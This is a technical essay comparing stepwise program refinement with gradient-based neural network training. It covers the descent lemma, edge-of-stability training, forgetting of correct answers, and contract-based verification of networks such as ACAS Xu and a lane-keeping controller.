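*Program Derivation by Correctness Enhacements* (2016) defines a refinement as covering more inputs, leaving less choice on the old ones, or both. The square-root derivation narrowed its specification by removing choice. After the first split, the first half of the program had to establish 0 ≤ *r* < *q* and *r*² ≤ *n* < *q*². For *n* = 10, *r* can be anything from 0 to 3 and *q* anything from 4 upwards. The step *r*, *q* := 0, *n* + 1 picks one of these infinitely many pairs. The second half has to work for every acceptable pair, so it works for this one and doesn't need to be checked again.

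A network with fixed weights has no such freedom. Even with its random initial weights, it computes exactly one output for each input and always finishes.

Language models usually pick the next word at random from the probabilities they compute. A gradient update to such a model counts as a refinement, but only because any such model refines any other, trained or untrained. A program that chooses at random refines another if all its possible results are also possible results of the other. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability above zero, so the set of possible next words is the whole vocabulary before and after the update, and the only guarantee is that some word will come out.

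### A finished network refines only itself

In *On the Notion of Correct Refinement of Programs*, Ralph-Johan Back (1980) defined refinement in a way that does not depend on any programming notation. A program *g* refines a program *f* if *g* satisfies every specification that *f* satisfies. If both programs always stop and always give the same answer to the same input, then *g* refines *f* only if the two programs give the same answer to every input.

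Suppose *f* and *g* are two such programs and *g* refines *f*. For any input *a*, *f* meets the specification "on input *a*, return *f*(*a*)". Since *g* meets every specification that *f* meets, *g* also returns *f*(*a*) on input *a*. So *f* and *g* agree on every input.

Refinement between such programs is therefore equality. Back proves more generally that, even for programs that sometimes fail to stop, *g* refines *f* exactly when *g* gives the same answer as *f* wherever *f* stops. *A Refinement Calculus for Logic Programs* uses the same order for programs written as logical rules. A refinement can thus add answers where there were none, which is useful for ordinary software because it can hang or crash, but a typical network already gives an output for every input.

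So a gradient update that changes any output, even in the sixth decimal place, does not refine the previous network. If users see only a label, such as "cat" or "dog", we can compare labels and ignore the numbers behind them. The proof then applies to the labels, and one changed label on one permitted input breaks refinement. This is so even when the change corrects a mistake, because the old network met the specification "call this picture of a cat a dog" and the new one doesn't.

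Back considers refinement when only some specifications count, which he calls more realistic because any real specification language can express only some of them. Refinement is then easier to achieve. For example, a new version of the ACAS Xu network would refine the old one, relative to the nine properties, if it had every one of the nine that the old one had. Two networks can therefore be compared relative to a chosen list of requirements, but the comparison doesn't cover anything off the list.

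*Programming Without Refinement* (Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues, 2018) proposes another way to order finished programs. For a given specification, one program is "more correct" than another if it satisfies the specification on every input where the other does. The paper shows that *g* refines *f* exactly when *g* is more correct than *f* with respect to every specification.

Their examples include the integer square root. The first program always fails. The second always answers 0 and is right only for *n* = 0. The third rounds the root up instead of down, so it is right only for perfect squares. The fourth subtracts 1 where the third rounded up, and is right for every *n* ≥ 0. For *n* = 3 the second, third and fourth programs answer 0, 2 and 1, so neither of the last two steps is a refinement, but no step in the sequence loses a correct answer.

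This is the closest that classical program development comes to training, since every intermediate version runs. The two still differ in what a step must preserve. Benabdelali and colleagues tested the four programs on 4,000 random inputs and measured success rates of zero, almost zero, 10 percent and 100 percent. A more correct program always has at least as high a success rate, however often each input occurs. But a program can also raise its success rate without becoming more correct, for example by handling ten new inputs correctly while failing on three it used to handle. Training optimizes the average, so it allows this kind of improvement.

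Benabdelali and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their method. The developer has to analyse much of the new program afresh at each step, whereas refinement fixes each decision once it has been verified. Each improvement must also come from a modest edit to the program text, which isn't always possible.

### What a gradient update does guarantee

A gradient update has a guarantee of its own, known as the descent lemma. Write *L* for the average loss, **g** for its gradient at the current weights, and *η* for the learning rate. The lemma also needs a measure of how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Optimisation researchers call this the sharpness; formally it is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. If the sharpness is at most *λ* everywhere between the old weights and the new ones, then

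*L*(new) ≤ *L*(old) − *η*(1 − *ηλ*/2)‖**g**‖²

where ‖**g**‖² is the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries. If the slope stayed constant, the update would lower the loss by *η*‖**g**‖². The change in slope can give back at most half of *λη*²‖**g**‖², and the formula subtracts one from the other. The bracket is positive as long as *η* is below 2/*λ*. So a small enough update always lowers the average loss, unless the gradient is already zero.

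This resembles a refinement law in form. It has a side condition, *η* < 2/*λ*, and once a requirement such as "the average loss is at most 0.2" holds, it still holds after every later update that meets the condition. However, this does not guarantee anything about any single example.

The straight-line model *f*(*x*) = *wx* + *b* shows the difference between a gradient update and a refinement step. Suppose the inputs 1 and 2 should both give the output 1. The model starts with *w* = 1 and *b* = 0, so *f*(1) = 1, which is right, and *f*(2) = 2, which is too high by 1. The mean squared error is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The gradient is 2 for *w* and 1 for *b*, so a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to *w* = 0.8 and *b* = −0.1. Now *f*(1) = 0.7 and *f*(2) = 1.5, and the loss has fallen to (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17.

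The update comfortably meets the descent lemma's condition. The sharpness of this loss is about 6.85 everywhere, so any learning rate below 0.29 is small enough. The lemma guarantees that the loss will fall by at least 0.328, and it actually falls by 0.33. But if the developer had required *f*(1) to stay within 0.1 of 1, the starting model would have met the requirement and the updated one would not.

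The output for 1 moved although its error was zero, because both inputs share the same two weights. In this model, correcting an error of *e* at input *x′* moves the output at input *x* by an amount proportional to *e* × (*x* × *x′* + 1). With *x* = 1 and *x′* = 2, the factor in brackets is 3, so *f*(1) falls by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Only the output at *x* = −0.5, where the factor is zero, stays the same. In a program, the developer could have written a separate branch for the input 2 and left the rest of the code unchanged.

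The requirement on *f*(1) does not conflict with the other example, because the weights *w* = 0 and *b* = 1 give the right answer for both. Training eventually approaches these weights.

| Updates | *w* | *b* | *f*(1) | *f*(2) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.69 | −0.10 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.123 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.13 | 0.032 |
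| 102 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.007 |

The loss falls at every update, but the model violates the requirement on *f*(1) after each of the first 101 updates. After the 102nd, it meets both requirements. A developer who compared only the starting model with this one would see an improvement with nothing lost, but the updates between them are not a sequence of such improvements.

Smaller steps do not help. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first three updates keep *f*(1) within 0.1 of 1, but the fourth does not. Even with infinitely small steps, *f*(1) would fall to about 0.60 before recovering, because the drop comes from the direction of the gradient.

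Without *b*, the model is *f*(*x*) = *wx*. Training settles at *w* = 0.6, where the loss is 0.1 and the gradient is zero. The outputs are 0.6 and 1.2, so if the developer required both to be within 0.1 of 1, neither meets the requirement.

A developer working by refinement would discover that the two requirements conflict. The first requires *w* to lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the second requires 2*w* to lie in that range, which puts *w* between 0.45 and 0.55. No number satisfies both, so the specification is a miracle in the sense of Morgan and colleagues, and the developer gets stuck before writing any code. Training, by contrast, returns a model and a loss of 0.1. The same loss could have come from a satisfiable problem with a poor learning rate or too few updates, and for a network with millions of weights, no two-line calculation tells these cases apart.

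### Training at the edge of stability

The descent lemma holds only if the learning rate is below 2/*λ*. In the two-example model, a learning rate of 0.3 is slightly too high. The first update raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.53, the second raises it to 0.57, and the weights swing back and forth more and more widely. Even if the learning rate starts below the limit, it may not stay there. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the limit falls during ordinary training until it reaches the learning rate.

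Cohen and colleagues computed the gradient on the whole training set at each update, to avoid randomness from batches, and measured the sharpness during training. While the sharpness was below 2/*η*, it tended to rise. When it reached 2/*η*, the weights began to oscillate, as they do in the two-example model, and the loss jumped, but training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 2/*η*, while the loss fluctuated over short stretches and fell over long ones. They call this regime the edge of stability, and found it in fully connected networks, image classifiers and a small language model.

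A tiny learning rate can avoid the edge, but it makes training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained VGG, a standard image classifier, in steps small enough to follow the slope exactly, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay safe throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 updates, compared with the 329 it took at a learning rate of 0.16. They also tried continually lowering the learning rate so that the loss fell at every update, but a fixed learning rate that often raised the loss did much better.

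Large training runs add a second complication, because each update uses a batch instead of the whole dataset. The lemma then applies only to the loss on that batch. The model without *b* has its best weight at *w* = 0.6. Updating it from there on the first example alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves the weight to 0.68. This lowers the loss on that example but raises the average loss over both examples from 0.1 to 0.116.

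For several years it was unclear whether the edge of stability mattered for language models, because measuring sharpness in a large network takes a lot of computation. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint they replaced the true loss with a simple quadratic approximation, cancelled out any downward curvature, and simulated further training at learning rates around the real one. They counted a run as at the edge if the simulation stayed bounded at the real learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one, which happened at many checkpoints. In one run, the simulation was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times.

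They also found exceptions. Training left the edge when the learning rate dropped far enough, as it normally does towards the end of a run. The smallest model also stayed away from the edge with batches of 256 sequences, though not with 512 or 1,024.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They trained a model of 150 million weights with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, then varied both the learning rate and the batch size. They conclude that most training happens at some edge of stability whatever the batch size, because of curvature with large batches, as in the 2021 experiments, and because of sampling noise with small ones. They argue that Cai and colleagues, who varied only the learning rate, could not tell the two causes apart. The two groups also use different quadratic approximations, so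 the disagreement may not be entirely about the facts.

Who is right matters little for the comparison with refinement. With small batches, the randomness of each batch already removes any guarantee that each update lowers the average loss. With large batches, both groups find that training operates close to the limit of what the theory covers.

Meterez and colleagues also saved a checkpoint after every 10 percent of the run and measured how long the quadratic approximation made at each one predicted the true loss with an error below 10 percent of the change in loss. Early in training, the approximation failed almost at once. From the checkpoint at 90 percent, it held for between 8.4 and 10 percent of the whole run, or nearly all of the remaining training. A simple model can therefore describe stretches of late pretraining well, which is more encouraging for theory. But it predicts the average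 loss, so it cannot tell a developer whether particular answers will be preserved.

### Correct answers that disappear during training

The two-example model lost a correct answer for a hundred updates and then got it back. Measurements on real networks show that this is common. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, introduced the term "forgetting event" for the moment when a network misclassifies a training example it previously classified correctly. They checked each example only when it came up in a batch, because checking every example after every update would take too much computation. Their counts are therefore lower bounds.

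"An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning" trained networks from five random seeds on each of three image collections and counted the examples that every network learned and none ever forgot. These made up 91.7 percent of the training set on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 75.3 percent when the pixels of all digits were scrambled in the same way. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the share was 31.3 percent. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks had a final error rate of about 4 percent on new photographs, which was competitive at the time.

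Forgetting was more than random fluctuation. When Toneva and colleagues applied random updates of a similar size to a network, examples flipped from right to wrong at most twice, and mostly less than once. The number of times an example was forgotten had a correlation of 89 percent between one seed and another. The most often forgotten examples were unusual ones, such as a truck against a brown background, and those with wrong labels. When they changed 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the network forgot every mislabelled example at least once. Some forgetting is desirable, since a network that learns a wrong label and then loses it has improved. Neither refinement nor the average loss distinguishes desirable forgetting from the rest.

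These experiments are old, and they concern training examples, which the network sees repeatedly. In *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, Stern and Weinshall (2024) looked at test images, which the network never trains on. For each pass *e* through the training data, they measured the fraction *F* of test images that the network got right then but wrong at the end, and the fraction *L* that it got wrong then but right at the end. The final accuracy is the accuracy at *e*, plus *L*, minus *F*. A rise in accuracy from 70 to 78 percent could mean that the network gained 8 points and lost none, or gained 14 and lost 6.

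Every network Stern and Weinshall tested ended up misclassifying some test images it had earlier classified correctly, even when its overall accuracy never fell. It had classified many of them correctly for a large part of training, so the earlier answers were not lucky guesses. Such losses were greater in larger networks and with less training data. As a remedy, Stern and Weinshall average the final network's outputs with those of a few earlier checkpoints, chosen to correct as many of the final network's mistakes as possible. On TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs, one version of this method raised accuracy from 65.0 to 67.0 percent. The improvement shows that the earlier checkpoints could still classify some images that the final network couldn't. The method requires engineers to keep those checkpoints, which no one refining a program needs to do to preserve correctness.

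*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives a clear case in which a falling loss hides a worsening skill. It tests Pythia, a family of language models published with 154 checkpoints each, on a small grammatical task. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives a drink to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Mary". By then "Mary" has appeared once and "John" twice. The scoring compares only these two names, so a model that guessed would be right half the time.

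The model with 160 million weights started near that level. By update 2,000 of 143,000 it was right on only 31.7 percent of the prompts, though it later became almost perfect. Between updates 1,000 and 10,000, its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell without interruption from 3.73 to 2.68, which means the probability it typically gave the correct next word rose from about 2.4 to 6.9 percent. The loss curve shows no sign of the period when the model did worse than a coin toss.

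Dahiya and Blondin also found the dip in nine further runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights. Accuracy fell below one half in all nine, to 27.7 percent on average. It also fell in models with 410 million and a billion weights, and with new names and new sentences.

Dahiya and Blondin's explanation is that two abilities develop at different times. Early on, some components of the model copy names that have already appeared, which raises the score of "John" because that name occurs twice. A component that lowers the score of repeated names becomes active only later. When they transplanted the mature version of this component into the model at its low point, they recovered 35 to 68 percent of the total improvement, depending on the model's size.

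A further experiment shows that one can't assume a part of a network plays the same role from one checkpoint to the next. Dahiya and Blondin overwrote the model's internal state at the second "John" with random numbers. At the low point, this raised the average score of the correct name, relative to the wrong one, from −0.75 to +0.17. In the finished model, it lowered the same figure from +3.79 to −0.34.

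This is an imperfect example of a model losing a property. At the start the model was right half the time by chance, so it did not forget a skill. At the low point, neither name was usually its first choice for the next word; on average the wrong name ranked about fifteenth and the right one about twenty-ninth. But a requirement such as "prefer the name that occurs once at least half the time" would have been nearly satisfied at the start and clearly violated one or two thousand updates later, without any rise in the loss. Engineers see the same pattern on a larger scale when they train a finished model further and it loses properties it had.

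### Steps that do have an order

Some operations on networks are refinement steps. In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens published Net2Net, a technique for enlarging a trained network without changing what it computes, so engineers can continue training the larger network instead of training one from scratch.

Suppose a unit in the network computes *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), and the next layer multiplies the result by 6. We can widen the layer by copying the unit and having the next layer multiply one copy by 2 and the other by 4, which still adds up to 6*h*. We can deepen the network by inserting a unit that computes max(0, *h*), which equals *h* because *h* is never negative. In both cases, a few lines of algebra prove that the new network gives the same output as the old one on every input, so by the equality argument it refines the old network.

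The step resembles the one in the square-root derivation when the programmer introduced a second variable *q*, which created room for later decisions. The programmer then used *q* under proof obligations, whereas Net2Net continues with gradient updates, which change outputs as before. Splitting the 6 evenly, into 3 and 3, would not help training, because the two copies would receive identical gradients and remain identical. One has to split it unevenly or add a little random noise, and the noise makes the equality only approximate.

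Inductive logic programming is a branch of machine learning whose steps have an exact order. Its programs learn logical rules from examples and background facts. Ehud Shapiro introduced refinement operators to the field in the early 1980s. A refinement operator takes a rule and returns slightly more specific versions of it, for instance by adding a condition.

Suppose Ruth is the parent of Paul and Clara, Paul is the parent of Nina, and the program must learn when *X* is a daughter of *Y*. It starts with the rule that *X* is always a daughter of *Y*, which accepts all 12 ordered pairs of different people. Adding the condition that *X* is female leaves 9 pairs. Adding the condition that *Y* is a parent of *X* leaves 2, Clara with Ruth and Nina with Paul, both correct.

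Each step can only remove pairs. Once the rule has rejected the false claim that Paul is Ruth's daughter, no further condition can bring it back. The same holds for true claims. If the program adds the condition that *Y* is female, the rule loses the pair of Nina and Paul, so the program can discard every more specific version of that rule without checking any of them. This pointwise guarantee is proved once for the operator and holds for every example, including those that nobody has collected.

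The order differs from the one in the refinement calculus. A more specific rule gives different answers from the old rule, so as a program it does not refine the old rule in the sense of *A Refinement Calculus for Logic Programs*. It does narrow the set of permitted answers, as refining a specification does. A learner that needs several rules also has to add rules, which enlarges the set of accepted pairs, but at each move it knows whether answers can be added or removed. The first gradient update to the straight-line model, by contrast, raised the outputs on one side of *x* = −0.5 and lowered them on the other. The dividing point shifts with later updates, and in a network of realistic size nobody has a comparable description of which answers changed.

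The drawback of this order is that someone has to supply the vocabulary. The program above could learn "daughter" because it already had "female" and "parent" as background facts. For a photograph, the facts are pixel values, and no one has found a short list of conditions on pixels that separates cats from dogs.

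## Dividing the work into parts

Refinement stays manageable for large programs because a step can concern one part and leave the others alone. In the square-root program, the part that chooses *m* has this specification:

*m* : [*r* + 1 < *q*, *r* < *m* < *q*]

Programmers call this a contract, as in Morgan's comparison. It is all that the person writing the loop and the person writing the part need to know about each other's work.

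In the original code for this part, *m* := (*r* + *q*) div 2, the sum can be too large for the machine to represent, even when *r* and *q* are not. A later programmer can replace the code with *m* := *r* + (*q* − *r*) div 2, which gives the same value without computing *r* + *q*. The replacement is correct because *q* − *r* is at least 2, so half of it, rounded down, is at least 1 and less than *q* − *r*. Because refinement is monotonic, the proof of the loop does not have to be redone.

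A contract also determines which component is at fault. The loop is wrong if it requests *m* when *q* = *r* + 1, and the part is wrong if it returns *m* = *q* after a valid request. Dijkstra's worry that doubts about individual components multiply no longer applies once every component has been proved correct.

### Layers without contracts

A network with two weights shows why its layers have no contracts. The first layer multiplies the input *x* by *a*, and the second multiplies the result by *b*, so the output is *b* × *a* × *x*. Suppose the output should be 4*x*, and we train on the single example *x* = 1 using squared error. The gradient for *a* is twice the error times *b*, so the change to the first layer depends on the current weight of the second.

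If both weights start at 1, training ends with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. If *a* starts at 1 and *b* at 3, it ends near *a* = 1.29 and *b* = 3.11. Both networks are correct for every *x*, but for *x* = 1 the first passes 2 between its layers and the second passes 1.29. If we combine the first network's first layer with the second network's second layer, the output is about 6.2 instead of 4. Neither layer is faulty, because nobody specified the number that passes between them.

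After training, one can describe what a layer does. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first layer of the first network produces values between 0 and 2, and the second layer turns these into values between 0 and 4. This description is like a contract, but it comes from the finished weights and may be false after the next update.

In his Software 2.0 essay, Karpathy says one benefit is that modules can "meld into an optimal whole". Engineers can connect two separately trained networks that have to work together and continue training, since gradients pass from the second network back into the first. He imagines a web browser that redesigns the low-level system instructions far beneath it to load pages faster.

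The two-weight network illustrates the problem. Suppose two teams each supply a module that doubles its input, so the network produces 4*x*. Now the requirement changes to 6*x*. Joint training moves both weights to about 2.45, which gives the right output, but neither module doubles its input any more. A programmer who kept to the first module's specification would leave *a* at 2 and change *b* to 3. Another program that uses the first module would still work after the programmer's change but would break after joint training. In Karpathy's example, every other program on the computer relies on the instructions that the browser redesigns.

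Training the parts together helps when only the final output matters, because gradients can find improvements that a fixed boundary between parts would rule out. But a contract between parts sets such a boundary, so a developer has to choose between the contract and those improvements.

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the problem in production systems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), summing it up as "changing anything changes everything". Altering, adding or removing one input to a model may change how it uses all the others after training. For example, a model that reads the same temperature from two thermometers may learn to give each a weight of one half. If one is removed and the model is retrained, the weight of the other doubles, even though that thermometer has not changed. The paper extends the principle to training settings and the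 selection of data. It also warns against training a second model to correct the output of a first, because a later improvement to the first may make the combination worse.

### Why accuracies do not combine

Kästner and colleagues examine a system that uses three models to write captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects it finds, from a vocabulary of 1,000, with a confidence score for each. A language model turns the list into 500 candidate sentences, and a ranker picks one. Besmira Nushi and colleagues studied the system's mistakes in 2017.

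The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had reported a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The language model had kept this odd sentence as a candidate, though it ranked it only 108th, and the ranker chose it despite the detector's low confidence. All three models contributed to the error, so a team with money to improve only one would not know which to pick.

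Another caption put a teddy bear on top of a computer, although the picture contained no computer. When the researchers corrected the detector's list by hand, the caption got worse and included a person who wasn't there either. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the greater confidence in "glasses" after the correction favoured sentences about glasses, and that the language model rated a person wearing glasses as more plausible than a bear wearing them. In tax software, by contrast, correcting one component may expose a bug that already existed in another.

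Engineers judge trained models by accuracy, which Kästner and colleagues say "does not compose nicely". Suppose one model turns speech into text, a second sorts the text by topic, and each is 95 percent accurate. Out of 1,000 recordings, the first gets 50 wrong. The second would also get 50 wrong, even with perfect transcripts. The pair gets 900 right if these are different recordings and 950 right if they are the same ones. The combined accuracy is therefore between 90 and 95 percent, or 90.25 percent if the errors are independent.

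These bounds assume that a wrong transcript always leads to a wrong topic. If the second model can sometimes find the topic despite a misheard word, the pair may do better than 95 percent. The bounds also assume that, on correct transcripts from the first model, the second errs only on the 5 percent it would get wrong anyway. If the second model was tested on carefully edited transcripts and the first leaves out all punctuation, the second may fail far more often, and the two figures put no limit on how often. Even under both assumptions, the range widens quickly as the chain gets longer.

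| Models in the chain, each 95% accurate | Lowest | If errors are independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 90.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 59.9% | 95% |
| 18 | 10% | 39.7% | 95% |

Baidu's self-driving system Apollo combines 18 models, according to Kästner and colleagues. Its engineers cannot work out the system's overall reliability from the 18 separate accuracies. The models don't form a single chain, so the last row does not describe Apollo.

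Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software does not always divide cleanly. They describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress, one that replaces "[:weather:]" with a forecast and one that turns ":]" into a smiley. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the closing characters that the weather plugin needs. Engineers deal with such conflicts by isolating components or by fixing a rule in advance, such as having a car always take the lowest of the speeds its components output. The same measures help with learned models. Kästner and colleagues also suggest that machine learning needs modules less because people divide programs to keep them understandable, while a training algorithm has no such limit on how much it can handle at once.

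### Proofs about a network and collisions in the air

The ACAS Xu networks advise a drone on how to avoid another aircraft. Their requirements are exact, so they avoid the difficulty with captions. Their designers first computed a large table of the best advice for each situation, then trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in about a thousandth of the space. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude.

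Researchers have checked many properties of these networks. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) ran several verifiers on ten properties, checking each on a selected network. The fastest verifier proved eight, taking at most seven seconds for each, and found counterexamples to the other two. All ten properties concern a single use of the network, not a whole encounter.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether a drone guided by the networks would avoid collisions. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the drone followed all advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. The networks gave new advice every second. They counted an encounter as unsafe if it began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart and ended with them less than 500 feet apart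 horizontally at the same altitude.

Bak and Tran worked backwards from the unsafe endings instead of simulating encounters forwards. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before each use of a network, which divided the endings into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they computed, second by second, which earlier states could have led there, stopping when no earlier state remained or the path reached a legitimate start. The search usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute. When they replayed such paths without the rounding, the original system also failed.

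In one of these encounters, a faster aircraft approached from behind while the drone was already moving out of its path, and the system commanded a turn that brought the drone back into it. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which represent the same direction, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

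Random testing would rarely have found these cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 unsafe ones on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and 0.07 when they were converging vertically. The backward search can also prove safety. For drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no unsafe path, though this proof holds only for the version with rounded inputs. The original system failed again at 964.1 feet per second.

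Flinkow (2026), in *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks*, sums up the result as "Verified safe in isolation, unsafe in closed-loop setting!" That slightly overstates what was verified, because two of the ten properties failed and none of the ten amounts to safety. The composition that failed was between a network and the physical system around it, repeated over time. Each property covers one piece of advice, but a collision depends on perhaps a hundred successive pieces and on the flight between them. No one had proved that networks with these properties, used every second, keep the aircraft apart.

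In stepwise refinement, the developer would have started from the collision requirement and proved that the network's contract implied it before writing any code for the network, just as a loop's invariant has to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. The ACAS Xu properties instead came from engineers' knowledge of what good advice looks like.

### Contracts around a whole network

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, start from the requirement on the whole system. They write *s* for the ordinary program, *f* for the network, and *e* and *u* for the conversions between real-world quantities and the numbers the network uses. Their proof has three parts:

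- for every function *h*, if *h* meets the contract, then *s* with *h* inside meets the system requirement;
- for every network *g*, if *g* meets the translated contract, then *g* with the conversions *e* and *u* around it meets the contract;
- the trained network *f* meets the translated contract.

The example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 unit per time step. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of at most 0.25, and the network adjusts the car's sideways velocity using the last two readings. The car must never leave the road.

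A little algebra yields the contract. In each step the car moves by its velocity plus the wind, so the distance it has just moved reveals their sum. If *p* is the car's position, *p*₀ its position one step earlier and *c* the network's output, then

next position = 2*p* − *p*₀ + *c* + (change in wind)

The network sees the readings *y* and *y*₀ instead of the true positions. Replacing *p* by *y* adds an error of at most 0.5, replacing *p*₀ by *y*₀ adds at most 0.25, and the wind adds at most 1. The car must stay within 3 metres of the centre, which leaves 1.25 for the rest. So the contract is

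if *y* and *y*₀ are between −3.25 and 3.25, then |*c* + 2*y* − *y*₀| < 1.25

Daggitt and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Agda that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. Their tool, Vehicle, translated the contract into the network's units, where −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375, and the automatic verifier Marabou then checked the trained network against it. If someone retrains the network, the new file must pass the check before Agda accepts the proof, but the argument about the car and the wind stays the same because, as with the midpoint, it relies only on the contract.

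The result depends on Marabou's answer being correct and on Vehicle reporting it correctly, since Agda does not check either. It also assumes that the network's arithmetic is exact. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy, and the formula *c* = *y*₀ − 2*y* meets the contract without any network. Their method needs a contract that someone can write down, so they don't expect it to apply easily to language or vision.

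CAISAR, the platform of Alberti and colleagues, also puts contracts around networks, with "requires" for the precondition and "ensures" for the postcondition. It can pass one contract to several verifiers. It adds unit conversions to the network as extra layers so that engineers can write ACAS Xu properties in feet and seconds, but this made checking harder. The verifier PyRAT proved six of the ten properties in the network's own units but only two with the conversions included, and ran out of time on the rest.

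CAISAR can also express requirements on two networks at once. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the standard format for verifiers cannot do this. That format also cannot refer to a network's hidden units, so an engineer could not use it to write a contract for an internal layer. Alberti and colleagues connected two networks in sequence and asked whether small changes to the first one's input could change the second one's verdict. One verifier rejected the property, probably because it found a counterexample, and two others gave no answer within an hour.

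CAISAR encodes this question by merging the two networks into one, rather than proving a contract for each and combining the proofs, so the work grows with the size of the merged network. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) found compositional techniques for verifying larger networks "largely missing" and cited one exception, for an automotive safety controller.

### One network for each subtask

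Another approach gives each part of a task its own network. It suits reinforcement learning, in which a network called a policy learns to choose actions that earn a high reward. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021), a high-level model splits a requirement such as "reach the target with a probability of at least 0.95" into requirements for subtasks, such as stages of a route through a labyrinth. Engineers can then train and test a policy for each subtask separately. The paper proves that if every policy meets its own requirement, some combination meets the overall one.

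The theorem doesn't establish whether a given policy meets its requirement, so the engineers estimate that from trial runs. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023) describes how the method uses these estimates to revise the requirements when a policy falls short, giving the weak policy an easier task and requiring more of the others. A developer who finds that no code meets a contract similarly goes back and changes the design.

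*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner et al., 2023) replaces the estimates with proofs. Each subtask is to reach a target region while avoiding an unsafe one, despite random disturbances. Training produces each policy together with a certificate, a function *V* that assigns a number to every state. *V* is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the subtask may start, and is at least some number *λ* > 1 throughout the unsafe region. Until the system reaches the target or *V* exceeds *λ*, each step must lower *V* on average by at least a fixed amount.

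The certificate resembles a loop's invariant and variant. A non-negative quantity cannot keep falling forever, so the system almost certainly ends up in one region or the other. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 or less and never rises on average has at most a 1/*λ* chance of ever reaching *λ*. With *λ* = 100, the policy therefore reaches its target safely with at least 99 percent probability. Žikelić and colleagues also prove a stronger bound, which helps when many policies run in sequence.

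If five such policies run in sequence, and each one's target region is the next one's starting region, the probability that all five succeed is at least 0.99⁵, or about 95.1 percent. The probabilities can be multiplied because each guarantee holds from every state in the policy's starting region, so it doesn't matter where in that region the previous policy finishes. The accuracies of the speech and topic models can't be multiplied this way, because an accuracy of 95 percent is an average over a test set, and the first model can change which inputs the second one receives.

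The boundaries between these parts are regions of space that a person can define in advance. The proof requires a mathematical model of how the system moves, and Žikelić and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment of nine rooms. Training has to stay within the boundaries, so the policies cannot meld as Karpathy describes, and a jointly trained policy might find a quicker route. The certificate covers each policy as a whole, and the layers within it still have no contracts.

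## Using the training objective as the specification

Contracts like the one for the car in the crosswind play no part in training; a verifier checks the finished network against them. Development would be simpler if the number that training improves could itself serve as the contract, because every improvement would then be a refinement step. An objective could do this if it met three conditions:

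- a good enough value implies the requirement;
- a better value preserves whatever an earlier value guaranteed;
- good values for the parts imply a good value for the whole.

Training objectives meet these requirements less well than the refinement order ⊑, which meets all of them. A program that refines a specification satisfies it, transitivity preserves the guarantees of earlier steps, and monotonicity allows refined parts to be combined.

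### Average loss

Classifiers, like language models, are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Some set of weight settings has an average loss of at most *c* on the training sample. Lowering *c* leaves a subset of those settings, just as fewer programs satisfy a refined specification. So a run whose loss falls steadily, which the descent lemma guarantees for small enough steps, refines one requirement, that the average loss on this sample is at most *c*.

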